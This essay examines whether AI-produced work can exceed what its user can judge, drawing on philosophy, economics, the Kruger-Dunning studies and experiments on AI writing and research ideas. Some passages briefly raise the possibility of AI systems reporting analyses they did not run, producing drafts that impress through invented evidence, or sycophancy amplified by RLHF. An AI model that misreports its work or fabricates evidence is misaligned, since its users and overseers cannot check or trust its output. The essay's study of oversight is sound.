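# Can AI Produce Better Work Than Its User Can Judge?

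## What is the claim that AI work cannot exceed its user's judgement?

Generative AI systems write essays, computer programs, data analyses and business plans. Many people hold that the quality of this work depends on the user, because only a user who can tell good work from bad will notice which the system has produced. A person who cannot spell will not notice a misspelling, or a correct spelling of a word they would have got wrong. A person who cannot tell a good idea from a bad one may adopt the bad one and drop the good one. This view leads easily to the claim that AI work cannot exceed its user's judgement.

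The claim also matters to companies, governments and researchers that want to know how capable AI systems are. An evaluator (a person or body that measures this) has the same problem as a user once a system's answers are better than any the evaluator could give.

Creel (2026) makes a strong version of the argument in a Times Higher Education column, *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They’re wrong about why*. "Mediocre thinkers produce mediocre work," he writes, and AI only lets them do it faster. A mediocre student's writing will improve with AI but stay below average, because the student "cannot recognise the gap" between the system's output and excellent work. A senior scholar with the same tool will specify the argument and the structure, then edit the draft to a standard that, in Creel's view, only an expert can recognise.

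### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and two inferences:

1. Judging a kind of work takes the skill needed to do it.
2. The user lacks that skill.
3. So the user can detect neither the errors in the AI system's work nor the places where it improves on their own.
4. So the user cannot get work above their own level, or cannot know that they have got it.

Both premises are weaker than they seem. Some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a diner who cannot cook can still tell when soup is burnt. Skill also comes in degrees, and how badly unskilled people judge other people's work is an empirical question.

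Even if both premises hold, the last step concludes that either the work will be no better than the user could have done, or it may well be better but the user cannot tell. The first conclusion is a limit on quality, and the second is only a limit on knowledge. The limit on quality does not follow from the limit on knowledge, but it is easy to accept the limit on knowledge and come away believing both.

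Suppose a poor speller writes a letter with 20 misspelt words and runs a spell checker, which offers the right correction for 19 of them and a wrong one for the last. If the writer accepts every correction, the letter will have one mistake. It will be better than the draft, even though the writer could not have produced it unaided and cannot tell by looking at it that it is better. If the writer instead judges each correction for themselves, with no more accuracy than a coin toss, they will reject about half of them and the letter will have ten or eleven mistakes.

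A user's ignorance does not by itself limit the quality of the work. It does damage when the user acts on it. The argument for a limit therefore also has to assume that nothing the system does well survives into the finished piece unless the user recognises it. That is false for the writer who accepts every correction, and only about half true for the writer who tosses a coin, because about half of the good corrections still survive.

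Creel grants that AI will "genuinely improve" the mediocre student's writing, so he does not put the ceiling at the user's own level. He denies only that the writing will reach excellence. He argues that the student cannot see the gap, but that cannot be the whole reason. A student who sees no gap and hands in the draft untouched gets whatever the system wrote, which is below average only if the system's unguided work is below average. Creel's conclusion therefore rests more on his claim that AI will not write at an expert's level unprompted than on anything about students. That claim is the part of his argument most likely to become outdated.

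A more careful version of the claim limits only what the user can know about the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics teaching, proposes that students should hand over to an AI system only work whose results they can independently verify. Verification means establishing that a piece of work is correct or meets its purpose. A student who cannot verify an integral may still receive a correct one, but would have been just as content with a wrong one.

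There are therefore three separate questions: whether the work is better, whether the user can tell that it is, and whether the user benefits from it. The speller who accepts every correction gets better work and benefits from it, but can't tell that it is better.

In *On Working with Wizards* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the first major paper of his academic career. The paper had taken him more than a year and had passed peer review. In under ten minutes, the model returned a critique that identified a small, previously unnoticed error involving numbers in two linked tables. Mollick checked and found that the model was right. It had outdone him on his own paper, and he could recognise this once he saw the error. He could not confirm the rest of the critique in the same way, because he did not know how the model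 had found the error or whether it had really run the other analyses it reported.

Good AI work may still not benefit users if they also need to learn to do similar work themselves. Osano cites a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school students unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4. Compared with students who never had the tutor, these students did better in practice sessions but worse on a later exam taken without it.

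### Spelling and ideas

Spelling has a ground truth, a correct answer that people can know without relying on whoever is judging the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the usual definition, information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence. Good and bad spellers alike can use a dictionary to settle whether "accommodate" has one m or two. Poor spellers are worse at knowing which words to look up, but with patience they could look up all of them. A dictionary can't settle every case, though, because it lists both "affect" and "effect", and the writer has to know which one they mean.

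Where no single answer is right, someone can still partly check the work against a specification, a precise statement of what the work must do. The essay *LLM verification* (2025) gives examples: a user can test a tax return against each of the tax authority's rules, or compare an infection-prevention plan with the relevant protocols. It recommends asking the AI system for both an answer and a way to verify it. This helps, but a plan can satisfy every protocol and still be poor, and a user who does not know the field cannot tell whether the specification has left something out.

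Most ideas have neither a ground truth nor a full specification to check them against. Suppose a café owner who isn't good at marketing asks an AI system for ten ways to bring in customers on weekday afternoons, and one of the ten is excellent. She picks the one that sounds most like what other cafés do and tries it for a month. Trade goes up a little, but the weather is also good that month, so she can't tell whether the idea caused the increase, and she never learns how the other nine would have done.

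Osano makes much the same distinction within mathematics. Some checks are "bounded", such as substituting a proposed solution into its equation to see whether the two sides agree. Others are "unbounded", such as deciding whether a growth process calls for an exponential model, in which growth keeps accelerating, or a logistic one, in which it levels off. Osano argues that an unbounded check takes roughly the competence needed to do the work. Often it takes more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. In *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) defines the "discernment horizon" as the line past which a person can no longer judge whether an answer is right. A proof checker, a program that tests the steps of a mathematical proof, works equally well on both sides of that line.

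The café owner could still get the excellent idea by asking for the system's single best suggestion and following it exactly, as the poor speller did with the corrections. But she lacks the speller's reason for doing so. It makes sense to trust a spell checker blindly because other people can test it against a dictionary and count how often it is right. Nobody can compile such a record for marketing ideas without some way of scoring them, and the scores come late and are hard to interpret, if they come at all, so she can rely much less on other people's checks.

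This limit matters most where people most want help. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), a study of expert researchers moving into a second field, describes an "expertise paradox" in which AI was most useful to them in the field they knew less well, where they were also less able to verify its output. Their experience in a neighbouring subject may still have helped them judge that output, and a complete novice would have less to draw on.

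### Where the user's judgement enters

A user's judgement can affect the work when they ask for it, choose what to accept, and correct what comes back. How much the limits of their judgement weaken the result depends on how much judgement the job requires of them at each step.

Asking includes choosing the problem, supplying material and describing what the work must do. Creel points to the political scientist Alexander Kustov, who used an AI agent to generate a widely read essay from his own social media posts and notes. Creel argues that a novice's half-formed posts would not have yielded that article. He is probably right about that article, but a short request can still produce substantial work. Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro a one-sentence instruction to criticise the paper's methods, work out better ones and apply them, although he also gave it the paper itself, which represented a year of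 expert work.

Choosing means picking among several outputs, or deciding whether to use the only one offered. The coin-tossing speller made the work worse only at this step. A user can avoid that harm by accepting everything, but the result is then exactly as good as the system's output, including any mistakes.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this kind. They watched 20 professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, spend 30 minutes with the same AI agent on a task that a large software company had used in hiring. The participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data with no record of who had left. This gap was noted in the written brief. Given only the brief, the agent used certain columns of the data to make a stand-in for the missing record, then used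 the same columns to predict that stand-in. The model was about 90 per cent accurate or higher, but it was only recovering the rule used to create the stand-in, so its accuracy didn't show whether it could predict who would leave.

Fifteen of the 20 participants handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to hand in an invalid solution. People with more expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they tended to finish less in the time allowed. Ma and colleagues designed the task to bring out this failure and treat their findings from 20 people as hypotheses, so the numbers are not a general rate. Accepting everything would have worked badly for these professionals, although it worked well for the poor speller, because the tool and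 the task were different.

Correcting is the most demanding task for users, who have to find a fault and know what to put in its place. In *Supervising AI*, Neely (2026) retells the experience of a consultant who described it in "What happens when we can't check AI's work?", an October 2026 article for the weekly business newsletter Supercompanies. The consultant had spent five hours with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turning a method for mapping workflows into an AI agent. Claude designed the data structures and wrote code that she says she could not have written and cannot fully understand. When Claude told her about an error they had both missed earlier, she took this as good news. An hour later, she began to worry that the code could contain any number of other errors, because Claude had found that one by chance.

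She cannot audit the code, so she questions the results. She had Claude build a visual display of what it had made, and she keeps asking why one workflow ranks above another or where an assumption came from. Neely compares this to questioning an expert witness about the conclusion and not the method, and he admits that it is slow and gives no certainty. The answers also come from the system whose work is in doubt, so she has to judge them too. She still needs them because she must explain the scores to her client, and "Claude told me" is not enough. She loses much of the benefit of even an excellent agent if she cannot explain its scores to the client.

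AI companies now have a version of her problem in their own research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They distinguish work that comes too fast for people to review from work that is too advanced for experts to understand, and they expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced. More reviewers or more time would help with volume, but not with work that is beyond the judge's understanding. Two lines of AI research address that harder case. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns only from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor.

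## Can people recognise ability greater than their own?

The claim that judging work takes the skill needed to do it goes back at least to Plato. In *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

He is questioning Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of who has knowledge and who lacks it. This would be a wonderful thing to have. People who had it would do only what they knew how to do, hand everything else to those who knew better, and so live without error. Socrates then asks how someone with this general knowledge, but no medical training, would test a man who claims to be a doctor:

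1. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, which is health and disease.
2. So the tester must examine the man on health and disease, and find out whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
3. Nobody can do either without knowing medicine.
4. So the tester would have to be a doctor too.

The same goes for every other skill, Socrates adds, since a craftsman can recognise only a fellow craftsman.

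Step 3 is the weak one. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can often see the results. One recovery proves little, because many people get better anyway, but a doctor whose patients regularly do better than other people's patients is probably not an impostor. The patient can also go by reputation. Socrates accepts that doctors can recognise one another, so a patient could ask other doctors, if the patient knows which ones are real. The patient can also cross-examine the doctor. Socrates tests people on subjects he says he knows little about, by drawing out what follows from their answers until they contradict themselves. This only catches impostors whose answers are inconsistent. None of these methods gives certainty, but they can help a patient choose better than at random.

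### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. In his version, two experts disagree, and a novice has no opinion on the subject, or none that he trusts enough to use. Jurors who hear rival expert witnesses are in this position, and so is someone who asks two chatbots about a tax rule and gets contradictory answers. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to believe one expert over the other while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. A user can get some version of all five for an AI system, but some are much weaker evidence than they would be for a person.

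Experts' arguments are the easiest evidence to get, but most of their premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. He can still notice when one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never rebuts hers, in which case she probably knows more. Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Such replies are almost no evidence that an AI system is right, since a language model can produce a wrong answer as quickly and fluently as a right one. An unanswered objection is still informative, and a user can look for one by asking two AI systems to criticise each other's answers.

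Agreement from other experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, under which the weight of a piece of evidence depends on this ratio:

(chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

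Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. She is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so her acceptance should raise a novice's confidence from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds multiply by four again, and the novice should be about 94 per cent sure. But if the second expert copies the first, he agrees whether the claim is true or false, so his agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 80 per cent.

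Asking the same AI model twice is much like asking a guru and then a follower, who will probably repeat what the guru said. Asking another company's model is better, but both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and users have few ways to find out how much the two have in common.

Test scores and ratings by independent evaluators are a rough equivalent of credentials for AI systems, but they are harder to interpret than a person's credentials. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also learned many things the exam doesn't test, such as how to examine a patient. It is riskier to assume this of a model with the same score.

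A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns no fee, but the company that trains it has commercial interests, and users cannot see exactly what the training rewarded.

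Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can assess it today, but on that day anybody there can check it by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the predictor knows something, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. This evidence is unusually plentiful for AI, because evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers. However, the record covers only the kinds of question whose answers somebody eventually learns, and the developer may replace the model with a new version that has no record yet.

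### Does using this evidence take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Levy (2024) argues that a novice needs expertise to use Goldman's evidence well. A well-prepared lobbyist can out-argue a real scientist. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much for their agreement to count. Deciding who is fit to assess the experts raises the same problem again. Industry researchers have interests that could bias them, but so do academics, who need grants and prestige. Even a track record can mislead, because new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic is good at fitting them, not that the car needed them.

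Levy thinks people use this evidence only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the established universities will trust a doctor with a degree from one of them. The same reasoning leads people who trust the wrong institutions to the wrong doctor.

His point about brake pads is the most relevant to AI. The flawed models in the study by Ma and colleagues also looked like good results, and recognising the flaws took some expertise.

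But Levy's pessimism goes too far for many everyday uses of AI. His main examples are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which well-funded people work hard to make bad experts look like good ones. He accepts that track records are sometimes easy to read, and says that disputes tend not to last when they are. Track records therefore work in those cases, and much of what people ask of AI is similar, since a user can see whether a formula adds up a column correctly. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, which contradicts the premise that judging takes the same skill as doing.

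Extending trust may also be all a user needs. A nurse with good reason to trust her hospital can rely on the AI system it has chosen, provided the hospital chose well. Levy is right that she can't check by herself whether it did. He would rather improve the signals people rely on than teach them to pick experts, and he compares such improvements to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally.

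### Buying what you cannot judge

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using them. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard examples. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine and the car runs again, the owner can't tell whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

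*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can exploit this. He can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or charge for work he didn't do (overcharging). All three happen. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In a study of taxi drivers, about 45 per cent took at least a short detour and 11 per cent overcharged.

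Even so, most people are better off with dentists than without them. These markets work as well as they do partly because of rules and habits that don't require the customer to judge the work. A warranty or a liability rule makes the seller responsible if the problem persists. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. A driver can ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot, which at least proves that he replaced it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, in theory and under certain conditions, sellers have no reason to recommend the wrong repair if customers can verify which repair they got. Sellers then set their prices so that they earn the same profit on a big repair as on a small one.

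Most of these remedies are designed for cases where an expert knows what the customer needs but may be tempted to cheat. An AI system may instead be wrong about what the customer needs, and removing the temptation to cheat doesn't correct that. Liability can help with both problems, but only if the failure is discovered and someone has to pay for it.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports market experiments with human and AI experts. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and didn't know which, but the expert always did. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6. One treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while the other cost 6 and fixed both.

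With no rules, a selfish expert will always give the cheap treatment. A customer who expects this, and can't judge the treatment, can still gain from buying if the price is low enough. The cheap treatment works half the time and is worth 10 when it does, so at a price of 3 the customer gains 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average, slightly more than from not buying.

In practice, the AI experts set their prices too high for this. When language models played both sides and experts were not liable for bad outcomes, no transactions succeeded. Without liability, human customers were also less willing to approach AI experts than human ones. Results were best when human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, and customers could see that objective. Many experts chose an objective that favoured the total gain over their own profit, and they won customers from the selfish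 experts. The improvement disappeared when customers could not see the objective.

This is encouraging, but the experiment made things easy for the customers. The experts' diagnoses were always right, and the objectives shown to customers were real. A user of a commercial chatbot can't count on either.

### How badly do unskilled people judge?

People also try to judge work directly, without much skill of their own. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) measured how well they do. In the study, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student decided whether it was correct or chose a better wording.

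Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students from the bottom quarter of the class and the 19 from the top quarter. They gave each student five classmates' completed tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as those of the whole class. The students estimated how many questions each classmate had answered correctly.

For each student, the researchers calculated the correlation between these grades and the true scores. A correlation of 1 means the grades rise exactly in line with the scores, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom students. The grades the top students gave were wrong by about 1.8 questions per test, and those the bottom students gave were wrong by about 3.5.

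The students then looked at their own tests again and reassessed themselves. The bottom students had answered 9.2 questions correctly on average but thought they had answered 12.9. Their scores put them at about the 10th percentile, meaning they had beaten about a tenth of the class, but they had placed themselves at the 61st. Seeing better work did not lead them to lower these estimates. The top students raised their estimates of their rank, apparently because they had assumed their classmates were as good as they were.

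The weak students were worse judges, but still better than chance. If 17 people graded at random, their average correlation would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.12. The weak students' average of 0.37 is about three times that standard error. A judge like this who picks one of several AI outputs will tend to do better than a random pick, but not as well as a skilled judge.

Grammar is also a favourable case for the claim that judging takes the same skill as doing, because both depend almost entirely on knowing the rules. Kruger and Dunning point out that other skills are different. Many basketball coaches understand the game very well but can't dunk, and art appraisers can value fine calligraphy they could never produce.

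However, weak judges are not always better than chance. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, students solved ten logic puzzles about cards. One puzzle showed cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break the rule, though it is tempting to turn it over. The weakest quarter of the students solved an average of only 0.3 of the ten puzzles. Half of the students, chosen at random, then had a short lesson in this kind of reasoning, and everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong. The weakest students who had no lesson marked 3.5 of the ten accurately, fewer than the five expected from tossing a coin. Those who had the lesson marked 9.3 accurately.

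These students were judging their own answers rather than someone else's, but a user who believes in a wrong rule could misjudge AI work in the same way, approving answers that follow the rule and rejecting correct ones that break it. The students also needed little teaching to become good judges of this one kind of puzzle.

### Does criticism of the Dunning-Kruger effect matter here?

Kruger and Dunning's paper is famous for a broader claim, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Critics say much of this effect is a statistical artefact. The economics blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) argues that the usual chart in effect compares people's test scores with the gap between their self-estimates and those scores. Because the score is on both sides of the comparison, a pattern appears even if self-knowledge is unrelated to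 skill.

If everyone guessed their percentile at random, the average guess would be 50 in every group. The bottom quarter's actual percentile averages 12.5, so they would seem to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points, and the top quarter would seem to underestimate themselves by the same amount.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated a version of this objection and replied that a statistical effect would produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas they found much larger errors at the bottom. This reply is weak, because most people think they are somewhat above average. Fortune (2023) reports that the lowest scorers put themselves ahead of 62 per cent of test-takers, and the highest scorers ahead of only slightly more, 68 per cent. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate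 themselves by only 22.5.

The logic lesson gives better evidence against the objection that the result is an artefact in the scores. Among the weakest students, those who had the lesson lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't have it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. An artefact in the scores can't explain this difference, because the lesson came after the test and so could not have changed anyone's score.

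The criticism doesn't apply to the grading result. The researchers compared the grades students gave their classmates with the classmates' true scores, and used the graders' own scores only to sort the graders into groups. Some students in the bottom group had probably just had a bad day, but that would make the two groups more alike.

The finding that weak students did not reassess their own ability after seeing better work is less secure. Part of their original overestimate may be an artefact, and a group of 17 is too small to rule out a modest change. The size of the gap between 0.37 and 0.66 is also uncertain, because each student graded only five tests and the difference barely reached statistical significance.

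## What is lost when a poor judge chooses among AI outputs?

Weak judges like those in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study can still gain by asking an AI system for several drafts and keeping their favourite. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much they gain and how much more a better judge would gain.

### A model of choosing

Suppose an AI system writes drafts of a letter, and an ideal examiner would give them 70 marks out of 100 on average. The standard deviation is 10, so about two-thirds of the drafts would get between 60 and 80. A letter the user wrote alone would get 50. The user rates every draft and keeps their favorite. Let r be the correlation between the user's ratings and the examiner's marks.

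Now measure both marks and ratings in standard deviations above or below their averages. If the two are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and a straight line describes how they rise together), then for every draft

quality = r × rating + error

where the error averages zero and is unrelated to the rating. The top rating among n drafts is, on average, the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight draws this is 1.42. Choosing by rating does nothing to the error, which still averages zero, so

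expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n draws)

In the grammar study, r averaged 0.37 for the weakest students and 0.66 for the strongest. With eight drafts, the model gives these results:

| Judge | r | Gain in standard deviations | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 1.42 | 84.2 |
| Like the strongest students | 0.66 | 0.94 | 79.4 |
| Like the weakest students | 0.37 | 0.53 | 75.3 |
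| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Mildly backward judge | −0.37 | −0.53 | 64.7 |

The weak judge loses about four marks compared with the strong one, but still ends up 25 marks above what they could have written. Even a user with no judgement at all, whose r is zero, gets the system's average draft, which in this example is 20 marks better than their own. Choosing well can add at most another 14 marks.

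When r is negative, choosing among drafts does harm. This could happen if the user thinks long words are a sign of good writing and the system's worst drafts have the most of them. This user would do better to take the first draft, but has no way of noticing that. Someone who could write a 68-mark letter unaided would do better to write it themselves than to choose this way.

Asking for more drafts is a poor substitute for judgement. The expected quality of the best draft rises slowly as drafts are added, so the weak judge would need about 110 drafts to match what the strong judge gets from eight. The strong judge needs only three to beat the weak judge's eight. The essay *LLM verification* reaches a similar conclusion in one of its formal sketches, where having more ideas is more valuable when it takes little effort to find out which ones are good.

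The model assumes that the judge is equally reliable about ordinary drafts and outstanding ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general formula that drops this assumption. Picking the top-rated of n drafts changes the average of any feature of the drafts by

n × covariance(feature, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the system's drafts that the judge rates no higher than this one. With eight drafts, a draft in the middle of the ratings has one-sixteenth of the chance it would have in a random pick, while one that out-rates 99 per cent of drafts has about seven and a half times the chance. So the judge's accuracy near the top matters far more than their accuracy overall. If a few drafts are impressive only because they contain invented evidence, a judge who is right about ordinary drafts can still choose badly, and asking for more drafts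 makes this more likely.

Polish causes a related problem. *LLM verification* treats a reader's impression of a document as its quality plus its polish. Polish used to be good evidence of quality, because people who wrote carefully usually also thought carefully. If quality and polish vary equally and correlate at 0.6, the correlation between impression and quality, r, is 0.89. If AI breaks the link between quality and polish, r falls to 0.71. Giving every draft the same high polish, which is how the essay describes the change, would not by itself harm this kind of reader, because the drafts would then differ only in quality. The harm comes when polish still varies for reasons unrelated to quality, or when the reader was judging by polish alone and now has nothing to go on.

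### Do ordinary readers and experts prefer the same writing?

Poems and stories have no answer key, so nobody can measure r for them as Kruger and Dunning did for grammar. The nearest substitute is to compare ordinary readers' judgments with those of experts.

Porter and Machery (2024) ran two experiments with poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets, which Davis (2024) describes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. In one, people guessed whether ChatGPT or a human had written each poem, and did slightly worse than chance. In the other, people rated how much they liked the poems, and preferred ChatGPT's. According to the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, these non-expert readers found the AI poems more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound than work by poets such as Sylvia Plath and T.S. Eliot.

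Davis, a computer scientist, thinks the readers preferred bad poems. A poetry professor at Virginia suggests their preference may simply be a matter of taste. If Davis is right, these readers had a negative r when they compared ChatGPT's poems with those of the great poets, but if the professor is right, they made no mistake. The experiments can't settle who is right because they measured only what people liked.

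*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger study that included experts. The researchers recruited 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing, mostly from leading American programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, got the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then read pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. The writers never judged their own work.

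The researchers reported the choices as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a higher number means a preference for AI. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages (0.13) and the general readers preferred the AI ones (1.82). The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on individual authors' complete works. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for the experts and 5.42 for the general readers. The experts chose the AI passage about 58 per cent of the time and the general readers about 70 per cent.

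By the experts' standard, general readers chose wrongly in the first comparison and rightly in the second. The system had improved in between, but their judgement hadn't. A publisher with no literary taste who preferred AI prose both times would have gone from buying work that experts disliked to buying work that experts preferred to their own colleagues' writing. This counts against the claim that a user's taste limits the quality they can get.

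In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave in the same kind of comparison. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This fits a pattern in the 2025 study, where experts, but not general readers, marked down passages that AI-detection software could identify. Clichés explained part of the experts' reaction. Fine-tuning removed most of these tell-tale signs, so the experts had fewer reasons to object.

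General readers in the 2025 study also disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality in the prompted condition, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers.

Low agreement between readers limits how large r can be. If every reader's verdicts correlate with some shared standard at r, then any two readers' verdicts should typically correlate by at least r × r. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is only roughly right, r can be at most about 0.64 for the experts and 0.28 for the general readers, whatever the shared standard is. With eight drafts, a judge with an r of 0.28 gains 0.4 standard deviations. So an ordinary reader who picks a story for other ordinary readers may not do much better than picking at random. Someone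 who picks a story for their own enjoyment doesn't have this problem, since their own taste is the standard.

An AI label can also distort ratings. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people judged AI-assisted creative writing to be less authentic and enjoyable even when the content was identical. This bias makes no difference when a user chooses among eight AI drafts, because all eight have the same label. It can matter when the user compares an AI draft with their own, since they may keep their own even if it is worse.

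### Can experts tell which research ideas will work?

Ideas, unlike poems, can be tested by carrying them out. This is expensive, but it gives a direct estimate of r.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, first compared human and AI research ideas by ratings alone. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, to write one idea each, and built an idea generator on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most of the writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them at about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas.

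Reviewers barely agreed on which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked how often one half's best and worst ideas were also the other half's. The halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same test gave 71.9 per cent for papers about language models submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers can see results. Reviewers' overall scores for the ideas correlated strongly with their ratings of how exciting the ideas were (0.85) and barely correlated with their ratings of feasibility (0.10).

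The study also found a limit to the benefit of asking for more drafts. The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Under the model above, a perfect judge choosing from 4,000 independent ideas would, on average, pick one about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with only about 2.7 when choosing from 200.

In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within the topics they preferred. They spent an average of 103 hours each, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper. A further 58 reviewers, again without knowing where each idea came from, scored the results:

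| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they finished behind. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because with only 43 projects, the difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

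Reviewers had often assumed that an idea would work. One AI proposal impressed them partly because it promised a study with native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced this study with automatic scoring to save time and money, and the new reviewers counted that against it. Six AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, but leaving all six out did not change the result. Mostly, the reviewers of the finished projects could see problems that weren't apparent in the proposals, such as weak comparisons, high computing costs or a method that didn't help.

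For the AI ideas, the correlation (r) between scores before and after was −0.09 overall, −0.32 for excitement and 0.17 for expected effectiveness. For the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16. With 24 ideas, these estimates are very imprecise, and the data are consistent with an overall r from about −0.5 to 0.3. The true r may also be higher than the estimate, because the AI ideas had already passed one round of selection, which leaves smaller differences to detect, and because the final reviews contain errors. Even so, there is little sign that these experts could identify the best ideas in their own field. If r is near zero, an expert who picks the most promising of eight AI ideas can expect one of average quality.

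The café owner couldn't tell which of ten marketing ideas was excellent, but a marketing expert might not have done much better without trying them out.

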